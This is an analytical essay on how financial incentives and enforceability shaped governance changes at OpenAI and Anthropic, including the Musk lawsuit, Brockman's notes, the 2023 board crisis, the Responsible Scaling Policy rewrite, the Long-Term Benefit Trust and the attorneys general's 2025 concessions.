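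Private records can expose a bribe, because the leader may admit in them what she denies in public. Judgement biased by incentives is harder to detect, because she gives the same reasons in private as in public. Two signs of it are that she ignores a problem while she stands to be rewarded, and that her reasons keep changing while her conclusion stays the same.

### The fight over control in 2017

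The best evidence of private reasoning at any of these companies comes from *Musk v. OpenAI*. Elon Musk, who had donated about $38 million, accused Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission and profiting from it. His lawyers obtained emails and Brockman's personal notes, and most of the founders testified.

The verdict provides almost no evidence about motives. The jury took two hours to find that Musk had missed a three-year deadline to sue, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge agreed with the jury and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk sued in August 2024, so the finding implies that he knew or should have known enough to sue by August 2021. OpenAI had therefore not completely hidden what it was doing, but its reasons could have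 been good or bad.

In the summer and autumn of 2017, the founders negotiated over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to hold most of the shares and be chief executive, and said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but expected his influence to fall to 25% as the board grew to sixteen people. Local News Matters reported that one proposal would have given Musk a bare majority of the shares, and Brockman and Ilya Sutskever 11% each.

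Brockman and Sutskever came close to accepting Musk's terms. On 20 September they emailed Musk and Altman to say they had made a mistake, because the terms could leave Musk with permanent control of AGI. They admitted that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they had not pushed on control because they thought their own shares were good enough.

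Money clearly distorted the two men's judgement. They said that the shares had kept them from thinking about the danger of Musk's control, not that they had recognised the danger and taken the shares anyway. The admission is credible because it embarrassed them in front of the people they were negotiating with. They also corrected the mistake at the risk of losing both partners, so money distracted them for a while but did not decide the outcome.

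In the same email, they told Altman they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They wrote that his stated reasons had changed and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Changing reasons are a sign of distorted judgement, but two colleagues' suspicions during a tense negotiation are weak evidence of it. They also credited Altman with standing his ground on long-term control of AGI, an issue they had been ready to ignore.

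At the trial Altman made a similar accusation, testifying that Musk had wanted both profit and control, and had wanted to pass the control to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Each founder had a good argument against letting another one control AGI, but none of those arguments showed that he should control it himself.

### Brockman's private notes

Brockman kept notes during these months, which Musk's lawyers called a diary. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 ruling that sent the case to trial, quotes an entry from September 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman added that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics". So he had at least three reasons to reject those terms: the danger to the world, which he raised with Musk, and his own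 freedom and the money, which he wrote about privately.

In court, Brockman said a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. The News International's *Musk vs OpenAI* quoted him saying "solving for the mission has always been my primary motivation". Both statements could be true, since someone with a primary motivation can have others too.

By then Brockman's stake was worth almost $30 billion, making him one of OpenAI's largest individual shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). He had put in no money of his own. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, so he owned about 3.5% of the company, and every 1% rise in its value made him about $300 million richer. Local News Matters reported that Musk's lawyer also questioned him about deals between OpenAI and other companies in which he had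 an interest.

The note about $1 billion explains the 2019 change better than it explains the removal of the profit cap in 2025. As a charity, OpenAI could not make Brockman a billionaire. The 2019 structure could, even with its profit cap, because the court order puts the overall cap at more than $250 billion, and 0.4% of that is $1 billion. Removing the cap may still have been worth a great deal to him, since 3.5% of $250 billion is only about $9 billion. The comparison is rough, because the limits differed between owners and some rose over time.

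### Was Brockman bribed?

Brockman's most damaging notes date from November 2017, when Musk was pressing his co-founders to stay with the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a B-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose). Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". The judge thought the notes could suggest that Brockman intended to deceive Musk. But she was deciding only whether the case should go to trial, which required her to read the evidence in Musk's favour.

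OpenAI replied with longer extracts and a different reading. It said Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time and agreeing not to recruit his staff. They never accepted. By OpenAI's account, Brockman was explaining why he should not make a promise he might break. That reading fits the sentence about lying fairly well but does not explain the one about making billions.

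The longer extracts also show many incentives. Altman said he cared most about getting the best results and wanted Brockman and Sutskever motivated. If they would be unhappy in the nonprofit, he was willing to "figure out the b-corp". Sutskever had only a mild preference for a for-profit company. Brockman cared about standing and looked forward to showing Musk that they could beat him at fundraising. In January 2018 he told Musk that OpenAI lost people "pretty much only on comp", meaning pay. Shares would help OpenAI keep the good researchers it needed and would also satisfy the founders' wish to own part of the company.

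Brockman's notes give mixed support to the argument from cost. He expected to need at most $150 million for 2018, and wrote that more money would not make the team faster "right now". However, $150 million was more than OpenAI ever raised in cash donations, and the founders thought they would eventually need $10 billion. The quoted entries are about raising money and contain little about compute itself. They suggest that OpenAI did need the money in the long term, but that this need did not make the question urgent that autumn.

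Brockman never says in the quoted entries that a for-profit company would be bad for the mission. He felt guilty about Musk, writing that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without him. Musk's lawyers had the notes and every reason to quote any doubt about the mission they found, so the lack of such a quote is fairly good evidence that Brockman was not bribed in the sense used here. He wanted to be rich, but he also seems to have believed that a for-profit structure was the right one.

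Incentives could still have distorted that belief. In March 2018, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. According to the order on FindLaw, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded open research so that others could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Scott immediately saw a conflict that Brockman, in his quoted notes, treated mostly as a problem with one donor.

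Wanting wealth is also not the same as betraying the charity. In *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026), Sam Brunson, a nonprofit law expert, says that charities may earn profits through a subsidiary. He thinks Musk would have needed an explicit promise that OpenAI would never create one.

### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO* explained that the board could do this because no investor controlled how the business was run, not even Microsoft, which owned 49% of a business worth nearly $30 billion. Altman owned no shares, which further weakened his influence with the board.

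Investors reacted quickly. Fortune (2023) reported three days later that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had offered Altman a job and said he would push for changes to the board's structure. Board Agenda (2023) quoted Nadella as saying it was "very clear that something has to change around the governance", and an unnamed investor as saying the structure "defies corporate physics". When OpenAI formally reinstated Altman later that month, Bret Taylor, the new chair, promised to "enhance the governance structure", according to Fortune (2023).

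Investors had always known that the nonprofit was in charge, but the crisis showed them that it would use its power against a successful chief executive without asking them. Suppose they had previously put the chance of this at 1% a year and expected it to destroy half the value of a $30 billion company. Their expected loss would have been $150 million a year. If the crisis raised their estimate to 10%, the expected loss would have risen to $1.5 billion a year.

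But investors also learned from Altman's return that a dismissal might not last. If they expected a dismissal to destroy only a tenth of the company's value, the expected loss would be $300 million. That is much less than $1.5 billion but twice the expected loss before the crisis. Under these invented numbers, investors would have reason to ask for a change, though not necessarily to insist on one.

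The evidence that the crisis led to the restructuring plan is circumstantial, and no public statement or document appears to link the two directly. OpenAI published the plan thirteen months after the crisis, by which time investors had made some of their money conditional on a conversion. Nadella had asked for changes, and the plan would have ended nonprofit control.

There is also good evidence that the idea was older. In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT and 21 months before the board dismissed him, Altman told Microsoft that he planned to restructure OpenAI. His reason was that having a nonprofit control the business caused problems "as we become a more commercial effort". The court order shows that one aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control to reduce "private benefit risk", since US charity law limits how far a charity may serve the interests of private individuals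 or companies. OpenAI proposed the same change in December 2024.

The crisis could still have mattered. In January 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion with the nonprofit still in control, so the 2022 plan was not urgent enough to delay the deal. After the crisis, investors had more reason to demand an end to nonprofit control. The most plausible account is that OpenAI's growing business created the wish for that change, and the crisis made investors less willing to wait for it.

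The 2022 plan also weakens two of OpenAI's public justifications, because it proposed removing the nonprofit from control before OpenAI made either one. The company claimed in 2024 that investors demanded a change, and Altman claimed in 2025 that the structure no longer suited a world of many AGI companies. OpenAI may have found new and better reasons for an old plan, but outsiders should give the latest reasons less weight because the reasons changed while the conclusion stayed the same.

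### Altman's missing shares

Altman reportedly held no direct equity in OpenAI in May 2025, when he announced the end of the profit cap. This is the best evidence that he did not do it for money. An executive with 3% of the company would have gained billions from uncapped shares. Altman might have hoped to receive shares later or profited through other investments, but those gains would have been less certain.

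His lack of shares is weaker evidence about control. He had no votes as an owner, so the board could remove him whenever it lost confidence in him, as it did in 2023. The December 2024 plan would have taken control of the business away from the nonprofit whose board had dismissed him, and it is hard to believe he was indifferent to this. But he had already wanted to end the nonprofit's control in 2022, before he had any personal grievance, and in May 2025 he accepted a plan that left it in charge. He accepted that plan under pressure from two attorneys general, so his acceptance does not show what he would have chosen freely.

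The interests of staff and investors also mattered. They owned part of OpenAI, and an ordinary share structure makes it easier for them to sell their shares. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI said the 2025 reorganisation had paved the way for OpenAI to go public. A chief executive with no shares still has to keep thousands of shareholders content, including many employees.

### What a pause would cost Anthropic

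Anthropic's rule was a promise to pause, so an incentive could explain the change only by making a pause less attractive. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified for Musk, described one such incentive. He said the value of AGI gives every company an enormous reason to be first, and each "feels that it needs to be in this race". He agreed that the same would apply to Musk if Tesla was developing AGI. But this incentive existed before Anthropic wrote its first safety policy in 2023, so it can explain the February 2026 rewrite only if it had grown since then.

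Anthropic's spending obligations could have increased its leaders' incentive to avoid a pause in development. The company gets much of its computing through long-term contracts with cloud providers, and such contracts typically require payment whether or not the customer needs the chips. A company that rents chips by the month can stop renting them during a pause, but one with a long-term contract has to find another use for them or waste the money. If it paid $1 billion a month and found no other use for the chips, it would waste $1 billion for each month of the pause.

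| Length of pause | Share of computing left idle | Payments wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | $0.6 billion |
| 3 months | 60% | $1.8 billion |
| 24 months | 20% | $4.8 billion |
| 24 months | 60% | $14.4 billion |

The figures are hypothetical, but they show that contracts do little to prevent a short pause, especially if the company can use its chips to serve customers or do safety research. They are a much bigger obstacle to the kind of pause Holden Karnofsky feared, which might have lasted years.

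Lost sales would probably cost more. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a training pause, but some customers would switch to rivals' newer ones. If keeping its promise to pause cost Anthropic a fifth of its revenue for six months, the loss would have been $240 million in the first half of 2025 and about $3.3 billion a year later, nearly fourteen times as much.

Investors and the government added to the pressure. Anthropic had raised a large funding round shortly before it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and new investors had paid a price based on fast growth. But the money also made a pause easier to survive. Anthropic's unspent cash in June 2026 was far larger than any of the losses in the table, so a pause would have threatened its market position more than its existence.

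Around the same time, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop limits on how the armed forces could use its Claude models. A company in a dispute with the government would have had reason to drop a promise to pause, because keeping it could make the company look more obstructive. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand, which is evidence that it would accept serious consequences to keep some of its limits. Those limits, however, did not stop the company from building better models, and neither did Google's old pledge on weapons stop Google.

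### What the co-founders' pledge rules out

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This weakens the simplest financial explanation, that they dropped the promise to pause because they wanted to be richer. Suppose a founder owns 2% of a company worth $1 trillion, and a pause would cut its value by 10%. His stake would fall by $2 billion, but if he had pledged to give away 80% of his wealth, only $400 million of that loss would come from the money he planned to keep.

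Even $400 million is a lot to lose, though someone who would still have $3.6 billion might not notice it. The pledge depends on the founders keeping their word. If they do, the rest of the loss falls on the causes they support, which would receive $1.6 billion less. A founder who cares about those causes may want to avoid a pause more for their sake than for his own wealth. He can think of the company's growth as money for medicine or safety research, and so feel generous when he protects it.

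So the pledge makes it less likely that the founders loosened the rules to enrich themselves, but it does not stop money from biasing their judgement. It also doesn't change their other incentives. A founder who gives away everything he owns can still want to run the leading AI company and feel responsible for employees whose savings are in its shares.

### When the safety policy began to change

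Karnofsky says he began pressing for a new policy in February 2025. If so, he cannot have got the idea from the funding or the dispute with the Pentagon a year later, or from most of the growth in revenue.

Karnofsky's account does not rule out that these pressures persuaded other people, since he could propose a change but not adopt it alone. Anthropic's leaders may have agreed with him in early 2025 and needed a year to write the policy, or they may have hesitated until a pause became too expensive. Dated drafts and records of the leaders' reactions would help show which happened. Karnofsky is also married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, so he is not financially neutral.

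He has said he wished the change had come much faster. He thought that if Anthropic waited until the old rule was about to force a pause, rivals would conclude that a company could scrap its safety commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. He also thought the rule might be fairly close to forcing one. This is a sensible reason to act early, but a company that only wanted to avoid a pause would also be wise to do so, because the change would look less suspicious.

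Karnofsky's way of judging safety rules makes the two motives even harder to separate. He wants the greatest reduction in risk for each unit of harm to the business. He says his reason is that rules that hurt the business for little benefit turn people against safety work, not that he values business goals for their own sake. On this view, harm to the business is itself a reason against a rule, even for someone who cares only about safety. As Anthropic's revenue grew, a pause became more expensive, which strengthened his argument for dropping the promise even if no one was greedy or dishonest.

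## Were the structures ever meant to bind?

If a company could always drop a rule at little cost, we don't need a change of belief or a new incentive to explain why it did. But the claim that OpenAI's and Anthropic's constraints "were never meant to bind" can mean four different things:

- *Insincere*: the leaders did not intend to keep the promise when they made it.
- *Revisable*: they intended to keep it, but openly kept the right to change it.
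- *Poorly enforced*: the law required them to keep it, but nobody was likely to make them.
- *Misread*: outsiders thought the promise was firmer than its text.

Suppose tenants believe their landlord has promised not to raise the rent for five years. He is insincere if he already plans to raise it next spring. The promise is revisable if the lease lets him change the rent with a month's notice. It is poorly enforced if the lease forbids an increase but no tenant can afford a lawyer. The tenants have misread him if he said only that he hoped to keep the rent the same.

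| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Insincere | Private plans, from the time of the promise, to drop it | Costly work to prepare for keeping it |
| Revisable | A published clause that allows changes | Leaders who told people the promise could not change |
| Poorly enforced | Breaches of a legal duty that had no consequences | An outsider who made the company comply |
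| Misread | Clear exits in the text, which readers overlooked | Descriptions by the company that left out the exits |

More than one of these can be true of the same promise. Only the charge of insincerity implies that the leaders lied, though a company that encourages a misreading also deserves some blame.

### The escape clause in the original idea

Anthropic's RSP followed the model that Holden Karnofsky had helped METR develop. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) said such a policy should specify what level of AI capabilities a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. METR thought widespread use of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

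METR's exception for companies with reckless rivals would let a company continue scaling "in some scenarios" if it believed that the risk from other developers was "unacceptably high" and had "exhausted other avenues" for preventing it. The company would have to admit to its employees, its board and state authorities that "their scaling is no longer safe". It would also have to say that the danger was immediate, keep working with governments to limit all developers, and answer for its decision to proceed.

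Anyone who read METR's post therefore knew that a company with an RSP might carry on when its rivals did. But to use this exception, the company would have to tell regulators that its own models might soon cause a catastrophe. That would frighten its customers and invite lawsuits, so it would probably use the exception only if it saw no alternative.

Anthropic could also, more easily, rewrite the policy. According to Karnofsky, the company could always do this, and the policy always warned that Anthropic might remove key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. It did so in February 2026. It explained its reasons at length, but it did not have to declare that its models were immediately dangerous, and Karnofsky does not think they were. The strict conditions on METR's exception could do little to restrain Anthropic, because it could change the rule instead.

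There were good reasons to allow revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the announcement of the 2026 rewrite, describes the RSP as an attempt to deal with risks that did not exist when the company wrote it in September 2023. Language models were mostly chatbots then, and by 2026 they could use computers and carry out long tasks alone. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the company published version 2.0 in October 2024 and version 2.1 in March 2025. Version 2.2 followed in May 2025, and after the rewrite Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by 8 July 2026. The company treated the policy as a working document, although many of these revisions may have had nothing to do with loosening it.

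### How Anthropic described its promise

Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast" and had committed to pause alone under some conditions, and he adds that "Anthropic is responsible for that". In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells the crew to ignore him if he asks to be untied. The plan works because the crew can refuse him, but nobody outside Anthropic could stop it from changing its policy.

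The company's own statements encouraged the impression. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government's recommended safety practices, Anthropic said it was adopting its policy "unilaterally". It called its commitment to pause training or delay new models perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". In May 2025, three months after Karnofsky began pressing for a rewrite, Anthropic still introduced the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

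In October 2023, an Anthropic researcher published a post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. He supported the public campaign for a pause in AI development but thought it lacked a coherent policy, and he proposed good RSPs as a necessary first step. He was arguing for such policies in general, so his title isn't evidence of what Anthropic had legally promised. Readers would still have expected a policy that could cause a pause. Karnofsky says that large voluntary pauses were never one of his main goals. Both men may have sincerely supported RSPs for different reasons.

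Another 2023 post, *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, said that adopting an RSP should be "a strong and reliable signal" that a developer will recognise when it is too dangerous to continue and will react appropriately. (ARC Evals is now METR.) It is hard for an RSP to serve this purpose if the developer can easily revise it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company will rewrite a rule before the rule first requires a pause, and an 80% chance that the company will obey the rule if it is still in force at that point. The chance that the rule will make the company pause is then only 40%.

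Some outsiders saw the promise as weak from the start. After the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* argued that no company had shown anything close to a responsible policy on which models it was willing to train. It credited Anthropic only with "something approaching" a responsible policy on how to release them. At least one person inside Anthropic, however, presented responsible scaling policies as a way to pause.

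### Was the promise to pause sincere?

There is little evidence that Anthropic was insincere. It did a lot of work to meet its ASL-3 standard, and it activated the standard's protections in May 2025 without proof that its model was dangerous. But following that part of the policy did not require a pause, so Anthropic's compliance does not show that it would have accepted one. No private records from 2023 have become public that would show what its founders expected to do.

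Karnofsky can speak first-hand about the idea he developed with METR, but he began spending much of his time advising Anthropic only about a year after it adopted its policy. His account is therefore better evidence of what METR wanted than of what Anthropic's founders intended when they made the promise.

He also says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had thought it dishonourable to loosen the policy later. This is good evidence that he always thought the policy could be revised. It also means the strict targets depended on an understanding that they could be loosened later, which much of the audience did not share.

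Anthropic's promise to pause did not protect people who had already relied on it, whereas a shop can change its refund policy but should in fairness honor the old terms for earlier purchases. Someone who took a job at the company because of the promise, or who thought it made regulation less urgent, could not go back and choose again.

Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that change is bad. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but that changing a policy shouldn't be hard regardless of the reason. That is right in principle, but the company knows its reasons much better than outsiders do and will describe them favourably, so some suspicion of changes that benefit the company is sensible.

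Anthropic could have reduced this problem without giving up the right to revise. For example, it could have promised to publish any loosening 90 days before it took effect, with a comment from an outside reviewer. Engineers could still have corrected bad rules, while employees and lawmakers would have had time to object.

The RSP was revisable, and nobody could enforce it the way a court enforces a contract, so it is misleading to call it a binding rule that Anthropic broke. Some people misread it, but Anthropic helped cause the misreading, so blaming careless readers is too generous to the company.

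### Who could change the Long-Term Benefit Trust?

Anthropic was more open about the limits of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of its directors. In the 2023 announcement, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others. It also disclosed "failsafe" provisions that allow large enough supermajorities of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

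The lawyers who designed the trust described the process in more detail. According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic could make important changes in three ways:

1. The trustees and the stockholders agree.
2. The trustees and the company's directors agree, but only until the trustees gain the power to elect most of the board.
3. A supermajority of stockholders acts without the trustees.

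Morley and colleagues said the last route protected stockholders against the trustees. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic reasoned that it would need fewer corrections as it learned how the trust worked, and that the stakes would be higher by then.

Neither the company nor its lawyers gave the percentages in these accounts, and the percentages greatly affect how easily a group can block a change. A group needs more than 33% of the votes to block a change that requires 67%, but only more than 15% to block one that requires 85%. In 2026 the seven founders probably owned around 14% of Anthropic and had a somewhat larger share of the votes. With an 85% requirement, they might have been able to block a change alone, and they almost certainly could have with the help of some employees.

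A high requirement therefore protects the trust from investors acting alone, but protects it much less from investors and founders acting together, as they might if the trust ever blocked something both groups wanted. Fortune called the investors' power to end the arrangement a "kill switch".

### Who could enforce the trust?

Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a goal and has no beneficiaries. Delaware law allows the trust agreement to name others who can enforce it. Morley and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's agreement names the company and groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They did not mention any public official.

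*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questioned the trust's strength partly because of this rule. The rule seems to be about making the trustees do their job, so it is less alarming than it first looks. The trust's power over the board comes from its Class T stock, and Anthropic noted that stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors, so the trustees could presumably go to court if the company refused to seat a director the trust had properly elected.

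The greater weakness is that if the trustees do nothing, the people with a clear right to complain would be the company the trustees are supposed to watch and the investors whose influence they are supposed to balance. The company also chose the first trustees, and the trustees must consult its directors and chief executive before appointing new ones.

For about five months in 2026, the trust had the right to a majority on Anthropic's board but did not have one. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examines the company's certificate of incorporation as it stood on 7 October, before the share offering. The trust could fill four of the seven seats, but one of its directors had resigned in May and it had not replaced him. That left three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

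The trustees may have had an innocent reason for leaving the seat empty, such as a long search for a suitable director shortly before a share offering. No crucial vote is known where filling the seat would have changed the result. Still, a power written into a company's documents is a weak constraint if its holder does not fully use it.

loops also found no rule in the certificate that let stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent. The failsafe presumably sat in the trust agreement, which was not public, and neither was a voting agreement that might have affected how the trust chose directors. The trust did have a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares.

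Later that month, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) said the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the directors who make up most of the board. The trust now needs a board committee's consent for one of those seats, as La Nación reported. If that change materially reduced the trust's rights, then under the 2023 terms either the trustees agreed to it or a supermajority of stockholders imposed it. If the trustees agreed, they helped weaken the body they were meant to protect, perhaps because they thought the whole package was reasonable.

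Anthropic also planned for the trust to lose its stock altogether. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the filing gave "long-term flexibility" as the reason for such provisions, and that directors would still have to follow rules about the company's public benefit purpose. Without the trust, though, the directors would answer to different people.

Anthropic was open from the beginning that the trust could be revised, which makes it hard to call the company insincere. Readers who thought the trustees had the last word missed the failsafe provision Anthropic had announced. But the company did not publish the provision's full terms, which made it difficult for outsiders to work out how strong the trust was.

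### How charity law gave outsiders power over OpenAI

Unlike the other constraints, OpenAI's nonprofit control was one that public officials could defend. A charity has no owners who can sue if its directors misuse its assets, so state attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so the attorneys general of both states had a role.

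The attorneys general became involved because the December 2024 plan would have taken control of a very valuable business away from a charity. They had to consider whether this was consistent with the charity's purpose and whether the charity would receive enough in return. Critics urged them to intervene. They had leverage because they could have gone to court, and even a long delay would have hurt OpenAI, which had raised money from some investors on the condition that it restructure by the end of 2025.

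OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep nonprofit control. In October the attorneys general agreed not to object to the final plan, after obtaining 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compared that plan with the earlier arrangements, and the table gives its assessment of six protections.

| Protection | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
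|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit controls the business | Yes, including its management | No | Through the choice of directors, and in safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general can supervise | Yes, through the nonprofit | Almost not at all | Yes, over the nonprofit's powers and the 20 concessions |
| Most directors are independent | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
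| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI helps a careful rival that is close to AGI | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, through its Charter |

The December plan did not guarantee any of the six, and the final agreement kept five at least in part. The comparison may exaggerate the officials' influence, because the December plan was a short announcement and OpenAI might have added some protections anyway.

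The nonprofit's financial position also improved. In January 2025 the press reported that it might receive a stake worth about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain estimated at 9% to 19% of the company. It ended up with 26%, worth about $130 billion. Much of the increase in value came from OpenAI's higher valuation, but the nonprofit also received a larger share of the company than that estimate.

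### Which safety powers did the nonprofit keep?

The OpenAI Foundation exercises its safety powers mainly through its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops models and can demand extra safeguards or stop a release. The Foundation also has a right to the information it needs from the company, including access to advanced research, models and employees. OpenAI cannot reduce the Foundation's oversight powers without the Foundation's approval.

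The exact extent of the committee's authority is unclear. The agreement requires the committee's powers to match what it did before the restructuring, but those powers are apparently set out in a September 2024 document that is not public. If OpenAI and the committee disagreed about, say, whether the committee could stop a model's training before release, outsiders might not know who was right.

Other shareholders can also remove directors the Foundation appointed. They need a two-thirds vote and cannot remove more than a third of the board within twelve months. If the Foundation's 26% counts in that vote and the Foundation opposes the removal, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. If the Foundation sold its shares, that figure would fall to two-thirds. The Foundation would keep its special right to appoint directors, but its appointees would be easier to remove.

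OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before any transaction that would narrow the Foundation's rights over the company, change who controls it or change its mission. The attorneys general can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to study the proposal. They also meet senior executives at least quarterly, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year.

Not For Private Gain suggested this could mean more supervision in practice than before 2025, even though the officials now have authority over less of the business. They could already supervise OpenAI if they chose to, but now they have regular meetings and a list of specific promises to check.

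### What the charity still lost

Not For Private Gain considered the outcome much better than the original plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It found the loss of the nonprofit's rights over AGI most poignant. Under the old structure, OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's licence did not cover it. The nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all. It no longer has that right, and its power over safety is only a partial substitute. An AGI might be safe and still put millions out of work, and the nonprofit might then have no safety reason to stop the company from selling it.

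The mission also has less influence on decisions that only indirectly affect safety. If legislators proposed a law that would delay OpenAI's next model, for example, the company's directors could weigh shareholders' profits along with the mission when deciding whether to lobby against it. Not For Private Gain specifically criticized the rule for not covering lobbying.

OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival survived in a weaker form than the table suggests. The attorneys general required the company to adopt the Charter, which contains the promise, as its guiding principles. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions". But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so the critics argue it does not legally bind the company. OpenAI's omission of the promise from its April 2026 principles matters more because the certificate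 doesn't contain it either.

The critics also worried that the Foundation's warrant could tempt it to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public. The warrant pays out only if OpenAI's shares become at least ten times more valuable over 15 years, which requires average growth of about 17% a year. They were also concerned that, although most of the company's directors must be independent, the company's board decides who qualifies.

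The most basic problem is still the overlap between the two boards. If the people who sit on both think mainly like company directors, the Foundation's power to dismiss the company's board amounts to their power to dismiss themselves. Both attorneys general said they would watch closely, and the directors must attend yearly training on their different duties, but having more directors who serve only the charity would be better than either safeguard.

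OpenAI's nonprofit control was legally binding, and the officials' intervention showed that they could enforce it. It may still be poorly enforced in the company's daily decisions, which officials see only at intervals. In 2019, OpenAI hoped its structure would last until it completed its mission, and the earliest known plan to end nonprofit control dates from 2022. Unless earlier records turn up, OpenAI's leaders more likely changed their minds about the structure than meant to discard it from the beginning.

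### Do constraints last longer when outsiders can enforce them?

The table compares the main constraints, along with those at xAI and Google.

| Constraint | Who could change it | Who could enforce it | Notice required | What happened under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic | Nobody outside | No set period | Anthropic dropped it |
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees with stockholders or, at first, directors; or a supermajority of stockholders | The company and long-term stockholders | Advance notice to the trust of certain major actions | It kept four seats but needs consent to fill one |
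| OpenAI's nonprofit control | OpenAI, unless attorneys general objected | Attorneys general | 21 days, since October 2025 | OpenAI kept part of it |
| OpenAI's profit cap | OpenAI, unless attorneys general objected | Attorneys general, through the nonprofit | No set period | OpenAI removed it and gave the nonprofit shares |
| xAI's status as a benefit corporation | Owners with two-thirds of the votes | Mainly shareholders | None to the public | xAI dropped it quietly |
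| Google's pledge on weapons | Google | Nobody outside | No set period | Google dropped it |

These cases fit only loosely with the idea that outside enforcement helps. Public officials had power over two of the six constraints, both OpenAI's. One partly survived and the other did not. Of the four without a public enforcer, three disappeared and the trust mostly survived. If the Foundation's remaining control is only nominal, then neither constraint with a public enforcer held.

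Anthropic's limits on military use of its models are another exception. The company refused the Pentagon's demand to drop them, though no outsider could have forced it to keep them. Leaders sometimes keep a promise because they believe in it, or because breaking it would alienate their staff.

Cost may explain the pattern as well as enforcement does, if companies keep the rules that cost them little and drop the rest. The profit cap could have cost investors enormous gains, and a long pause could have cost Anthropic billions. Nonprofit control turned out to be cheaper, since OpenAI raised a record sum with it in place.

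But cost does not explain why OpenAI first tried to end nonprofit control and then kept it. The same leaders ran the company throughout, and the same kinds of investors were asking for a simpler structure. The officials' review was the most important known difference between December and May, and OpenAI said its talks with them contributed to the decision. This is better evidence than the comparison between companies, although OpenAI was also under pressure from critics, former employees and Elon Musk's lawsuit.

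Enforcement also depends on learning of a change in time to stop it. xAI's critics learned of its change about fifteen months late, when there was little left to prevent. The attorneys general get 21 days' warning, which is short but lets them act before a transaction closes. Anthropic's trust has a similar right to advance notice of some decisions, but the public does not.

OpenAI may provide a second test if it asks the attorneys general to relax the 2025 terms before it goes public. If they refuse and OpenAI goes ahead with the terms intact, the case for outside enforcement will be stronger. If they agree, the Foundation's powers will have depended on who was in office.
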